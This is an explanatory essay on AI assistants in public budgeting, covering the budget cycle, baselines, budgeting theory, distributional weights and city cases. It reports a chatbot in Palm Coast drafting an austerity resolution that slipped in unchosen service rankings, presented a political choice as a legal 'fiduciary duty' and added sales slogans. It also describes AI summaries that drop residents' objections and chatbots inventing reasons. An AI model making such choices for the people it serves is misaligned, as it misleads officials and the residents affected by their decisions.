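# How an AI assistant should handle value tradeoffs when helping draft public budgets

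## How a public budget is made and where an AI assistant comes in

A public budget is a government's plan for raising and spending money over a fixed period, usually one year. It sets out how much the government expects to collect, where the money will come from and what each department may spend. Once a council or legislature adopts the budget, it also legally authorizes the spending. Much of the work of preparing a budget is forecasting, building spreadsheets and writing explanations, and finance offices have begun to give some of this work to AI assistants, which are language models that answer questions and draft text or figures on request.

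A budget also determines who pays and who receives. Money spent on road repair cannot also keep a library open, and choosing between them takes a value judgement about which matters more. Evidence alone cannot settle that. People disagree about such judgements, and they elect mayors, councils and legislators partly to make them. An assistant that drafts a budget line can make one without being asked to. How it should behave depends a good deal on which step of the budget process it is working on and who has authority at that step.

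### The yearly cycle

American cities follow similar steps in making a budget, though calendars and job titles vary. Staff could use an assistant in nearly all of these steps. Cook's *Embracing AI in the Budget & Finance Office*, a slide presentation from the software vendor OpenGov, lists projecting revenue, comparing planned with actual spending, drafting council memos and budget narratives, and answering residents' questions by chatbot. Because the list comes from a vendor, it shows what is on sale but is only weak evidence of how cities use these tools.

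The cycle usually starts with a revenue forecast. According to the City of New Hope's *Budgetary Process*, the clerk of this small Alabama city prepares one in late May and sends each department its instructions, under guidelines the mayor sets. Forecasting is one of the most technical parts of budgeting. An assistant can project sales tax receipts from past years or estimate how far they would fall in a recession.

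Department heads then say what they need. In the City of Jacksonville's *Budget Process*, they file two requests, one for the cost of continuing current services and one for "enhancements", and the budget office checks and changes the first. An assistant can check a request against last year's spending. It can also write a persuasive justification for a parks director, but the budget officer who reads it needs something closer to an audit.

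The executive then prepares a proposal. According to the Georgia Municipal Association's *A Budget Guide for Georgia’s Municipalities*, a budget officer compiles the requests into a first balanced draft, and the city manager then adjusts it using "knowledge of the political goals of the governing body". In Jacksonville, the elected mayor makes the final decisions on the proposal and presents it to the council by mid-July. This is probably the most delicate stage for an assistant to work on. Requests normally exceed the money available, so balancing the first draft means choosing which requests not to fund in full. In the Georgia process, an unelected official writes that draft before the council has seen anything.

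The council makes the final decision on the budget. According to the Georgia Municipal Association, the mayor and council of a Georgia city set priorities during the year, review the proposal and vote on the final budget in a public meeting, at least a week after a public hearing. In Jacksonville, the council's finance committee questions department heads about the mayor's proposal and amends the figures with help from the council's auditor. Two public hearings follow, and the full council must approve the budget before the fiscal year starts on October 1. Residents can speak at these hearings, but they don't vote on the budget. An assistant might summarize the proposal in plain language for residents, sort their comments by subject, or work out what a council member's amendment would cost.

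After the budget is adopted, departments can spend within limits. According to MTAS's *Budget Process/Cycle*, guidance for Tennessee cities from the University of Tennessee, state law bars a city from spending money from almost any source except under an adopted budget ordinance. During the year, staff track how results differ from the plan. One of Cook's sample prompts for this work is a request to summarize a public works department's third-quarter variance, with a focus on deviations above 10%. Auditors then examine the year's accounts. MTAS starts the cycle with this audit because it shows officials how accurate their last estimates were before they make new ones.

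Cook sensibly recommends that humans review everything an AI system produces for a government, because these systems can present invented data with confidence. A reviewer can catch a wrong number by checking it against the ledger, but a priority that nobody chose is harder to catch because the figures around it may all be correct.

### What counts as a cut, and what has to balance

Calling a budget proposal a "cut" or an "increase" requires a baseline, the level of spending or revenue it is compared with. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, defines a baseline as an estimate of spending, revenue, deficit and debt under current law and policy, in a 2005 glossary that Budget Counsel reproduces. For programs that need a yearly vote, the baseline is the latest enacted amount, adjusted for inflation. Jacksonville's "current service level" is a different baseline,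 because the cost of running the same service can rise faster or slower than prices in general.

The difference can determine whether a budget is reported as an increase or a cut. Suppose a library system spends $10 million this year. With 3% inflation, a baseline built GAO's way would be $10.3 million, but a pay agreement raises the cost of the same staff and opening hours to $10.5 million. A proposal of $10.4 million is then a 4% increase over this year's dollars, an increase of about 1% over the inflation baseline, and a cut of about 1% from the cost of keeping the same staff and hours. All three descriptions are accurate, and an assistant that writes "library funding rises" has chosen one of them.

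Some spending is barely open to debate in a given year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what federal bills would cost, classifies programs as discretionary if annual appropriation acts control their funding. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, continues under standing law without that yearly vote. These are federal terms, but cities have a similar division. One city charter in eCode360, an online library of local laws, lets the council raise, lower, add or delete any item in the proposed budget, except that it may not change spending required by law, a union contract or the city's debts.

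The same charter forbids the council to increase spending above expected income plus cash reserves unless it also raises more revenue. This is a version of the balanced-budget rule that binds many local governments. Georgia law requires every local government to balance its operating budget, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Laws, Regulations, and Principles Governing the Budget Process*. The local news outlet Signal Cleveland reports that Cleveland must pass a balanced budget each year for its general fund. A general fund is a city's main account, which takes in general taxes and pays for everyday services such as police and parks; water and sewer systems usually keep separate accounts. The rule is not universal. *Are California Cities Required to Have Budgets?* (2013) finds that no state law explicitly requires California cities to have a budget, though other laws make one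 essential in practice.

A budget can also count as balanced when a government spends more than it collects that year. Kentucky's constitution, in *Section 157B. Adoption of budget required for cities, counties, and taxing districts*, bars a city from spending more than the year's revenues. But it counts uncommitted reserves from the previous year as revenue, so a city can cover a shortfall from its savings until they run out.

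A government can comply with a balanced-budget rule by raising taxes or cutting spending. The Tax Policy Center reports research finding that US states, nearly all of which have such rules, are more likely to cut services than raise taxes to comply. Cities may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to treat cuts as the neutral response to a shortfall just because they are more common.

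### Key's question and Wildavsky's reply

None of these procedures settles what the money should be spent on. In *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory*, V. O. Key (1940) complained that American writers on budgeting had concentrated on forms and procedures and neglected the basic problem of how to decide "to allocate x dollars to activity A instead of activity B". Key, a political scientist, thought economists could help, since economics studies the use of scarce means that could serve several ends, and budget officers, "besieged by spending departments", almost always face scarcity.

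But according to Kelly's *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform* (2005), Key found that neither economic theory nor a theory based purely on the relative power of interest groups could determine the best use of public funds. He concluded, in a passage Kelly quotes, that the choice comes down to "value preferences between ends lacking a common denominator". For example, an analyst can price an hour of library opening and a filled pothole in dollars, but somebody still has to decide how much the hour in the library is worth, and to whom.

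Key also distinguished between how efficiently an agency pursues an end and how much that end is worth compared with others. Budget reviews tend to mix the two questions, and Key thought they were "hopelessly intermingled" in practice. Without good measures of performance, reviewers haggled over individual items (three clerks, two messengers, seven stenographers). Key suggested that better measures should free them to argue about the relative value of services. An AI assistant could do much of this measuring well, which would give officials more time for that argument but would not settle it.

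Aaron Wildavsky, the most influential American scholar of budgeting in the following decades, argued in a 1961 article that the task Key had set was "impossible to fulfill". A theory that told governments how to divide their money would have to prescribe what governments ought to do, which is what people in a democracy contest. He thought the crucial question was "whose preferences are to prevail". *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (Jones and McCaffery, 1994) reviews the article at length.

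According to Wildavsky's *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), nobody reconsiders the whole budget each year, partly because the calculation is beyond human capacity. Participants start from the base, roughly what an agency received last year, and bargain over a small change to it. Each agency expects a fair share of any increases or cuts. Participants also have settled roles. In the federal government of the time, agencies pushed for more money, the president's budget office trimmed most of their requests, House committees looked for further cuts, and the Senate heard appeals.

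This account describes a period as much as it describes budgeting in general. Jones and McCaffery show that Wildavsky revised it as American politics changed. Small adjustments to a base work when people broadly agree on what the government is for. By 1984, Wildavsky wrote that the trust and comparable accounts behind the old strategies no longer existed. Wildavsky thought the existing process worked better than its critics supposed, but never claimed that last year's figures were right. In Wildavsky's view, the status quo had no "special magic", and inertia and ignorance might explain it just as well as wisdom.

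Still, last year's figures strongly influence the new budget, partly because of law. According to MTAS, Tennessee's budget law requires a budget to include each department's spending for the previous year and reasons for "recommended departures from the current appropriation pattern". It therefore requires reasons for changing the pattern but not for keeping it. An assistant that builds a draft from last year's spreadsheet adopts the same presumption in favor of existing spending, along with whatever bargains produced those figures.

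Wildavsky also argued in 1961 that any change in budget procedure big enough to have an effect would alter who gets what, although reformers liked to present such changes as neutral improvements. Bringing an AI assistant into the drafting is a change in procedure. If Wildavsky was right, it will alter who gets what unless it has no effect.

### A city with an $8 million gap

A fictional example city makes the problem concrete. It has 40,000 households and a general fund of $200 million, which is what current services will cost next year. Forecast revenue is $192 million. The law demands a balanced budget and the city has no spare reserves, so it must close a gap of $8 million. Staff have worked up three ways to do it:

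- a flat fee of $200 per household, which raises 40,000 × $200 = $8 million;
- a property tax rise of $0.80 per $1,000 of taxable value, on a tax base of $10 billion that is assumed to be all residential, which raises $8 million;
- a 4% cut across the board, which saves 4% of $200 million, again $8 million.

The third option is simplified because it treats the example city's whole fund as open to cuts. A real city could not cut its debt payments or break its union contracts. If these obligations took up a quarter of the fund, the other $150 million would have to shrink by 5.3%.

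All three options balance the budget, and so does any mixture of them. Write *f* for the fee in dollars per household, *t* for the tax rise in dollars per $1,000 and *c* for the percentage cut. Then, in millions of dollars, the budget balances whenever

0.04*f* + 10*t* + 2*c* = 8.

A $100 fee, a $0.20 tax rise and a 1% cut would together close the gap (4 + 2 + 2). So would endless other combinations, and the arithmetic doesn't rank them. Used alone, either the fee or the tax would take $200 from the average household, but they would divide the burden differently among households. The across-the-board cut is as much a choice as the other two, though it looks the most impartial because every department loses the same percentage. It applies Wildavsky's fair share to a loss and keeps last year's ranking of services, which a council might want.

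Suppose the budget officer asks an assistant, in one line, to close the gap. If the assistant replied with a finished draft, it would be choosing one of many possible solutions, and therefore who ends up worse off. This raises three questions. When should the assistant stop and point out that the request involves a distributional choice, a budget decision that makes some groups better off relative to others? When should it defer, and to whom, given that the budget officer, the mayor and the council hold different powers at different steps? What should it refuse to write, even for someone with full authority to instruct it?

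## What governments have asked AI to do with their budgets

Governments have used AI to explain budgets to residents, analyze past spending, draft budget text and propose cuts. The AI's room for choice grows roughly in that order. When a chatbot answers questions about an adopted budget, the council has already made the decisions, but a chatbot that proposes cuts may be making decisions the council has not yet discussed.

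Reporters have documented each kind of work in a different American city: Rochester Hills, Jacksonville, San José and Palm Coast. None of the cities appears to have published an evaluation of its AI's budget work, so the record mostly covers what officials asked the AI to do and what they did next.

### Explaining a budget and summarizing residents' replies

Rochester Hills, Michigan, used an AI chatbot to answer residents' questions about its 300-page budget. The city was an early user of Financial Engagement, a platform that the budget software company ClearGov launched in May 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, the platform turns budget data into short summaries with charts. It also collects residents' views through polls, surveys and open-ended questions, on the web or by text message. Cleveland, Placer County in California and an Ohio library system also took part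 in the early trials.

This use is probably safe for many questions. A resident who asks what the city spends on parks needs a number from the budget. But in *New AI tool helps cities explain spending decisions* (Andrews, 2026), ClearGov's chief executive, Tyler Davey, says residents also want to know why a city repairs one bridge and not another, or why it hires police officers instead of teachers. A chatbot can answer those questions from the budget only if officials wrote their reasons down. If they didn't, the honest answer is that the budget gives no reason, but a language model can easily make up a plausible one.

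The city also used AI to summarize residents' replies, a task that leaves more room for choice. Hundreds of comments arrived within weeks, on subjects from roads to public safety. Joe Snyder, the city's chief financial officer, wanted to hear from people other than the "vocal minority" who come to every council meeting. According to Davey, the city used AI to summarize the comments on walking routes near schools and brought the summaries to council and board discussions while it was considering a levy to pay for pathways.

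Suppose forty residents ask for safer paths near schools, and ten of them add that they would not pay a new tax for them. "Residents want better pathways near schools" is an accurate summary, but it omits the objection most relevant to the tax. A council member who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

Officials still made the decisions in Rochester Hills. It is unknown how well the AI helped them, because nearly everything public about the project comes from ClearGov, through a news release, a case study and Davey's interview. Even the city officials' remarks reached the press through the company's material. Neither news account includes an error rate for the chatbot or compares the summaries with the original comments, and there seems to be no independent evaluation.

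### Searching past spending for savings

In January 2025, Mayor Donna Deegan's administration in Jacksonville, Florida, signed a contract with C3.ai, a company that sells AI software to large organizations, to examine three departments: public works, libraries, and parks and recreation. Jacksonville Today's *Jacksonville tests artificial intelligence in city budget process* (2025) puts their combined operating budgets at about $168 million. The city supplied three years of revenue and spending data, and the software was to look for patterns that the mayor's officials could use to prepare the next budget.

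The three-month pilot, which also covered work on revenue forecasting and resilience, had a list price of $500,000. Microsoft contributed $450,000 in credits and C3.ai another $40,500, so the city paid about $9,500, or 2% of the list price. A pilot is easy to approve at that price, so the city's participation is weak evidence that it would find the tool worth buying. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the result.

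Some of the work was almost entirely fact-finding. Wanyonyi Kendrick, the city's chief information officer, said that large vendors sometimes charged different prices for similar work in different parts of the city. People struggle to spot these differences across thousands of invoices, but staff can check the ones that software finds.

Staffing is harder to assess. Deegan said the city was "not looking to reduce our workforce", but also that the analysis might reveal vacant positions it didn't need. The length of a vacancy doesn't establish whether the city needs the job, because that depends on what service it wants to provide. If a library branch has failed to hire a children's librarian for a year, the spending data will show the unspent salary but not the story hours the branch canceled. An analysis built on past spending could therefore treat a hiring problem as evidence that the position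 is unnecessary.

Formally, the mayor and council kept their usual roles and the AI made no decisions. Deegan promised a public dashboard about the city's AI and said her office would brief the council and its finance committee once the pilot had produced hard budget data.

No results from the budget pilot appear to have been published. *City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services* (Lister, 2026) reports a list of the city's AI uses that a city spokesperson gave in June 2026. The list included processing invoices, reviewing permits, managing contracts and matching pets with adopters, but not the budget pilot. The city may have dropped the project, absorbed it into other work or left it off the list. The stated purpose of using AI had also changed. The spokesperson said that the mayor's office and department directors had told employees to use AI to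 serve the community with potentially fewer staff.

Seattle has published more about its pilots, because its council asked during the fall 2025 budget process for quarterly reports on AI. According to Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), the city had completed eight pilots. It was expanding three, had ended four and had not yet decided on one. A tool that screens building permit applications cut the average intake time by about half. Employees who tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat estimated that it saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week. Neither result concerns a budget, but the report, unlike Jacksonville's list, lets the council see that some pilots were not worth keeping.

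### Drafting budget text

San José, California, used ChatGPT to help draft its $5.6 billion budget for the fiscal year that began in 2025, according to the Associated Press story *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2025). Mayor Matt Mahan also uses ChatGPT for background memos, and his aides use it for talking points.

The case is good evidence that a big-city mayor will openly use a chatbot on a budget, but O'Brien does not report which parts of the budget ChatGPT worked on, what instructions it received or how much of its text survived. "Helped draft" could mean that it shortened the mayor's introduction, or that it suggested which programs to protect, which would give it much more influence over a city of roughly a million people.

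Mahan told O'Brien that "you still need a human being in the loop" and that users have to verify the output independently. Like Cook's advice, this works better for catching wrong figures than for judging emphasis. If a chatbot drafts a budget message that opens with public safety and mentions libraries on page nine, a fact-check might find no errors.

In a smaller example from San José, Andrea Arjona Amador, who runs electric mobility programs in the transportation department, set up a customized version of ChatGPT to organize correspondence and deadlines for grant proposals. It then helped her draft a 20-page application that won $12 million for electric vehicle chargers, though the Trump administration later rescinded the money. Readers expect a grant application to argue for one project, but residents may reasonably expect a budget document to be more neutral.

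By July 2025 San José had bought 89 ChatGPT licenses at $400 each, and it planned to train 1,000 employees, about 15% of its workforce, by 2026. The city had reported no major mishaps. Mahan thought employees in areas such as finance and grant writing could become 20% to 50% more productive, but O'Brien cites no measurement of the effect on the budget or on the time spent preparing it.

### Proposing cuts: the Palm Coast resolution

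Much more is known about Palm Coast, Florida, because the local news site FlaglerLive published the full text of an AI-written budget proposal and the mayor's covering email.

The proposal responded to a threat to the city's income. On June 2, 2026, the Florida legislature put a constitutional amendment on the November ballot that would raise the homestead exemption, the part of a main home's value on which the owner pays no property tax. The exemption would rise from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and to $250,000 in 2028. Property tax supplied $43.2 million of Palm Coast's $67.6 million general fund. Homes generated about 90% of local tax revenue, according to FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Mayor Norris Calls for 'Austerity Budget'* (2026).

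On June 8, Mayor Mike Norris emailed the city manager and the city attorney what he called "a shell" for an austerity resolution, and acknowledged that AI had drafted it. The resolution would have committed the whole council, though Norris has one of its five votes and the city manager runs the administration.

Its first section would require the city to "fund only core services in this order": police, fire and emergency medical services, water and sewer operations, road safety maintenance, and trash collection. All other spending would be "secondary." The preamble made "Cut First. Tax Last." the budget's governing principle. Later sections would freeze hiring outside public safety, close administrative offices on Fridays, suspend new festivals and arts grants, reduce mowing and streetlight hours, and charge everyone except low-income residents the full cost of recreation programs. The city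 manager would have 45 days to turn this into a line-item budget.

Almost every section of the draft contains a contested priority, a ranking on which informed people disagree. According to the preamble, for example, the council has "a fiduciary duty" to eliminate non-essential spending before it asks for new taxes or fees. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Whether to cut services before raising taxes is a political question, but the phrase makes one answer sound like a legal obligation to residents.

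The ranking of services would also have shifted more of any cuts onto lower-ranked services. Public safety takes about 49% of Palm Coast's general fund, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Palm Coast Mayor Norris calls for austerity budget as revenue growth slows* (2026). If the council protected it completely, every 1% cut to the whole fund would require cutting everything else by about 2%. In the example city, exempting half of the general fund would turn the 4% cut into an 8% cut for the remaining departments.

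Two of the five "core" services don't compete for this money. Water and sewer operations and trash collection have their own funds, supported by customers' fees, so ranking them above parks frees no property tax revenue. It only makes parks, planning and code enforcement look more expendable.

Several other proposals had already been carried out. FlaglerLive pointed out most of them within two days, and so did *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework*, a report by the local radio station 93.1 Coast Country.

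| What the AI draft proposed | What Palm Coast already had |
|---|---|
| Create a stormwater fee | A stormwater fee |
| End the general fund subsidy for trash collection | A separate trash fund that runs on customers' fees |
| Merge finance with procurement | One 15-person department that does both |
| Charge users for recreation programs | Fees for most recreation services |

The draft also contradicted itself. Its last clause barred the council from considering any new fees until it had "fully implemented and documented" sections 2 to 5, but section 4 was mostly new or higher fees.

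Norris had caught some of these errors. He warned in the email that "AI doesn't know we have a stormwater fee", and he left the city manager and staff to judge whether merging parks with public works made sense. People who knew the city could find such errors quickly, but it was much harder for them to tell whose priorities the text reflected.

Norris has not made the prompt public. The principle of cutting first was very probably his, since he told a budget workshop on June 9 that he had asked staff to look for savings before considering new revenue. There is no similar evidence about who chose the order of the core services, the Friday closures or the suspension of arts grants. Norris may have dictated them, or the chatbot may have added them because austerity resolutions usually contain such provisions. FlaglerLive thought the content was largely AI-driven but could not tell to what extent.

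Some leftover chatbot text at the end of the email is more informative. Under the heading "How to use it at the podium", the chatbot offered three lines for presenting the plan, including "We cut admin before we cut cops." It then asked whether Norris wanted estimated dollar savings for each item and offered to take figures from the last adopted budget. The chatbot had therefore ranked the city's services, proposed cuts and written slogans to sell them before estimating what any cut would save. Nothing in the published text marks the ranking as a choice for the council to make.

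### What the Palm Coast council did next

At the June 9 workshop the council agreed to consider an austerity resolution, which Norris had proposed only verbally. The city attorney questioned whether it would intrude on the city manager's job. Members were less enthusiastic once they read the draft. Ty Miller said he had expected a general discussion of savings, "not specific measures like not fixing roads, turning off the street lights". Theresa Pontieri, the vice mayor, said her priorities were public safety, infrastructure and economic development, in that order. The draft did not count economic development as a core service and would have suspended travel for it.

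On June 16, Pontieri (2026) went further in a published response, *Why I Reject Mayor Norris's Flawed, AI-Generated Austerity Budget Proposal*, arguing that governing requires human diligence and deliberation by the council. At that day's meeting, she told colleagues that decisions "can't be based on AI" or include items the city could not carry out, according to the City of Palm Coast's *City Council Business Meeting Minutes* (2026). The council discussed the proposal, but the minutes record no vote on it, and neither do the city's minutes for July 7 and July 21. The council seems to have let the resolution drop without a formal decision.

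On July 14 the city manager, Mike McGlothlin, recommended a property tax rate of $4.2296 per $1,000 of taxable value as a starting point, up from $4.0893, according to the City of Palm Coast's *City Council Workshop Meeting Minutes* (2026). FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Council Struggling to Match Budget Needs* (2026) reports that even that rate left a $3.3 million gap between needs and revenue, including the cost of nine new sheriff's deputies. A week later the council voted four to one to make the recommended rate its legal maximum, with Norris in favor and Pontieri opposed.

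Members then argued over what to cut. FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Council Considers Deep Cuts* (2026) describes proposals to fund five deputies instead of nine, halve the code enforcement staff and reduce payments to an animal shelter. FlaglerLive reports that on July 28 McGlothlin told the council the administration had cut everywhere it could while still doing its job. If the council wanted to spend less, he said, "we need a mission change", meaning lower service levels. On June 16 and July 21, he had already asked members to specify service levels. He needed the council to state what the city should do less of, which is roughly what the AI draft had supplied.

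The Palm Coast city council gave its staff a revenue target. According to the City of Palm Coast's *City Council Budget Workshop Minutes* (2026), the council told them to prepare one budget at a tax rate of $4.1387 and another at that rate plus inflation. The $4.1387 figure was the "rolled-back" rate, which raises the same revenue from existing properties as the year before. Three days later the city laid off six employees and a seventh resigned, saving about $700,000. The seven worked in code enforcement, animal control and planning. According to FlaglerLive's *Seven Palm Coast Employees Escorted Out of City Hall* (2026), the administration was under strict orders from the council to reduce the budget, though internal problems in code enforcement may also have contributed to the departures.

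On September 23 the council unanimously adopted a budget at the rolled-back rate of $4.1387. *Palm Coast City Council Adopts Budget, Millage Rate*, from 93.1 Coast Country, described this as lowering the tax rate. The rate was lower only than the maximum the council had set in July. It was about 1.2% above the rate in force in June, because existing properties had lost value and the city needed a higher rate to collect the same amount from them. Whether the rate went up or down depends on the baseline, as with the library budget that was both an increase and a cut.

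FlaglerLive had predicted in July that the result would look more like Norris's austerity budget than the one the administration recommended. The AI draft should not get credit for that, because property values were falling, the amendment was coming and several members already opposed higher taxes. Pontieri, the draft's sharpest critic, was also among the most eager to cut spending. She proposed that code enforcement officers stop patrolling and only answer complaints, which would have eliminated 11.5 positions, but the idea lacked the votes. The council also departed from the draft's clearest priority. The draft ranked police first, but two members wanted to pause all hiring of new deputies, and the final budget funded fewer than the sheriff had requested.

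Florida voters approved the amendment on November 3 with 62% of the vote, two points more than it needed (Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Florida approves Amendment 3 tax cut*). The AI draft's title overstated the change by calling it "the elimination of property tax revenue". In 2028, the owner of a main home assessed at $400,000 will still owe tax on about $150,000 of its value. But the city will lose a lot of revenue, and it has not yet made most of the choices in the draft. Norris said after the September vote that Palm Coast might need to charge fees it had so far avoided, such as a utility fee, and that he would push to cut spending first.

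## Separating facts and forecasts from political choices

People who knew Palm Coast found the factual errors in the mayor's AI-written draft within days, but nobody could tell from the text whose priorities it contained. An assistant can make priorities easier to identify by sorting each line of a request, before drafting, as a fact, a forecast, a legal limit or a value judgement. Different people can correct each kind. An accountant can check a fact against the ledger, a lawyer can check a legal limit, and a forecast can be compared with next year's receipts, but only someone with authority over the budget can settle a value judgement.

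Suppose the example city's budget officer sends the assistant four sentences: "Parks received $10.0 million last year. Revenue next year will be $192 million. State law requires a balanced budget. Hold parks and other non-essential services to 2% growth." Each sentence is of a different kind, and all four leave room for a choice, though only the last one looks political.

| Sentence | Kind | Choice it can hide |
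|---|---|---|
| Parks received $10.0 million last year | Fact | Whether last year is the right comparison |
| Revenue will be $192 million | Forecast | Whether to risk a shortfall or an unnecessary cut |
| State law requires a balanced budget | Legal limit | Whether to balance it with cuts, taxes or fees |
| Hold non-essential services to 2% growth | Value judgement | Who decided which services are non-essential |

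Legal limits are easy to overstate. The balanced-budget law requires the example city to close its $8 million gap, but not by any particular method. A union contract may fix rates of pay without fixing the number of staff. Some laws only require officials to consider something. British public bodies, for example, must "have due regard" to advancing equality for legally protected groups. An official who never considers how a closure would affect disabled residents has probably broken that duty, but one who considers it carefully and closes the building anyway may not have. If the council could lawfully do something else, the assistant should not write that the law requires the proposal, as the Palm Coast draft nearly did with its "fiduciary duty" to cut first.

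The fourth sentence is an instruction, and the budget officer may well have the authority to give it. The assistant can follow it without using the term "non-essential services," which would suggest to the council that somebody has already settled the ranking. It can instead write "services the budget office proposes to limit to 2% growth," which describes what happened.

### Parks funding, up 2% or down 2.9%

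As with the library budget, whether a parks budget counts as an increase or a cut depends on the baseline. Suppose the same parks service will cost $10.5 million next year, and the draft gives parks $10.2 million. That is 2% more than last year's $10.0 million but 2.9% less than the same service will cost.

The assistant can include both comparisons by writing that parks would receive $200,000 more than last year but $300,000 less than the current service will cost. With both figures, a taxpayer can see whether the city is spending more, and a parent can see whether the pool will keep its hours.

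British practice leans toward the second comparison. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires analysts to include "business as usual", the outcome expected if current arrangements continue, as a benchmark for the other options. That is sensible, but the $10.5 million combines facts with a forecast of wages and fuel prices and an assumption that this year's service is normal. A council member who thinks the parks department is overstaffed would dispute that assumption.

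A third comparison is with the other departments. A 4% across-the-board cut to the cost of current services would leave parks with $10.08 million, $120,000 less than the draft gives them. By this comparison, parks might fairly be described as protected, even though their budget is 2.9% below the cost of current services.

The most misleading option is to switch baselines within one document. Suppose police received $50.0 million last year, the same service will cost $52.5 million, and the draft budget gives them $51.5 million. An assistant could write that parks funding rises 2% while police funding falls 1.9%. Both figures are correct, but together they wrongly suggest that parks do better. Compared with last year's funding, police gain 3% and parks gain 2%, and compared with the cost of current services, police lose 1.9% and parks lose 2.9%. An assistant should use the same baselines for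 every department, even when a department's own request uses a more flattering one.

### Counting a dollar according to who receives it

While a baseline changes how a decision looks, the methods analysts use to rank projects can change the decision itself. The most common method is cost-benefit analysis, which estimates in money what a project is worth to everyone it affects, adds up the results and compares the total with the cost.

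Suppose the example city can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Road repairs would bring $3.0 million of benefit to households with incomes of $100,000, while a better bus service would bring $2.4 million to households with incomes of $40,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors the roads because it counts a dollar of benefit the same no matter who receives it.

Many economists object that an extra dollar matters more to a poorer household. They adjust for this with a distributional weight, a number that counts a dollar of benefit for more or less according to the recipient's income:

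weight = (reference income / recipient income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 0 every weight is 1, so a dollar counts the same at every income. At η = 1 a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar for a household on $40,000 counts 2.5 times as much as one for a household on $100,000. At η = 1.3 it counts about 3.3 times as much.

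With a reference income of $60,000 and η = 1.3, the weight for the richer households is 0.6^1.3, or about 0.51, and the weight for the poorer ones is 1.5^1.3, or about 1.69. These weights reduce the road benefits to about $1.54 million and raise the bus benefits to about $4.07 million, so the bus service now ranks well ahead of the road even though neither project has changed.

The ranking turns where the two weighted benefits are equal:

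3.0 × 0.6^η = 2.4 × 1.5^η, so 2.5^η = 1.25 and η ≈ 0.24.

The reference income cancels out of this comparison, so the city doesn't need to choose between its own median income and the nation's for this purpose. The choice would matter if the city compared weighted benefits with an unweighted cost. If each project cost $2 million, the road repairs would fail that test with a reference income of $60,000 and pass with one of $100,000.

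An assistant can explain the turning point to a council without mentioning η. It can say that the bus service comes first for anyone who thinks a dollar is worth at least 25% more to a household on $40,000 than to one on $100,000. Most council members could say whether they agree with that, but far fewer could say whether they prefer an η of 0.2 or 1.3.

### The weights in British and American guidance

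Governments have published different values for η. UK government guidance, as updated in February 2026, uses 1.3. Analysts adjust incomes for household size, since $40,000 supports one person better than four, and then use the national median income as the reference. They must also show the unweighted estimate next to the weighted one.

The Treasury has used a different number for a closely related purpose. When analysts compare benefits in different years, they assume that people will be richer later and that an extra pound will then matter less to them. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the elasticity for this calculation at 1.0, directly after listing research estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25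 for both purposes "for simplicity". The Treasury has formally responded to the review, so an assistant should look up the current value rather than rely on its training data.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, adopted weights in November 2023 in a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing federal regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the final text recommended an elasticity of 1.4 but still required the traditional unweighted estimates. On January 31, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version. OMB did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version, which has no such weights. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances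 in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still describes the 2023 text as rescinded. A language model that learned about Circular A-4 from documents written in 2023 and 2024 could easily present 1.4 as current U.S. policy.

Here is what each value does to the two projects, in millions of dollars.

| η | Where the value comes from | Road repairs | Bus service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted analysis | 3.00 | 2.40 |
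| 0.24 | Turning point | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1.0 | HM Treasury, for discounting | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| 1.3 | UK government, for distributional weights | 1.54 | 4.07 |
| 1.4 | Circular A-4 of 2023, since rescinded | 1.47 | 4.23 |

In this case, using weights changes the ranking whether η is 1 or 1.4. For other projects, the value of η could matter. If the bus service brought only $1.0 million of benefit, the ranking would flip at an η of about 1.2. The roads would rank higher at η = 1.0 and the bus service at 1.3, so an assistant that copied the elasticity from the wrong Treasury document would reverse the recommendation.

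Supporters of weights sometimes present them as a correction of fact. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) welcomed the 2023 circular for fixing "a clear empirical flaw", the failure to account for the declining value of extra income. Evidence supports such a decline. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, by Freeman and Groom, collects British estimates from several methods. Surveys of life satisfaction give an elasticity of about 1.32, the income tax schedule about 1.5, and people's purchases of insurance about 2.19.

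The methods measure different things, though. The tax estimate assumes that Parliament designed the tax schedule so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing, but actual schedules also reflect bargaining, avoidance and the need for revenue. Using the estimate to set weights carries old political settlements into new decisions, as starting from last year's budget does. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that there is no objective method for comparing wellbeing between people, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. Hammitt also finds that, at the same income, weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left. A council that treated the weights as a simple measurement would have trouble justifying why it valued a pensioner's dollar as much as that of a younger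 person with the same income.

Hammitt's position seems right to me to the extent that it separates the evidence from its use.

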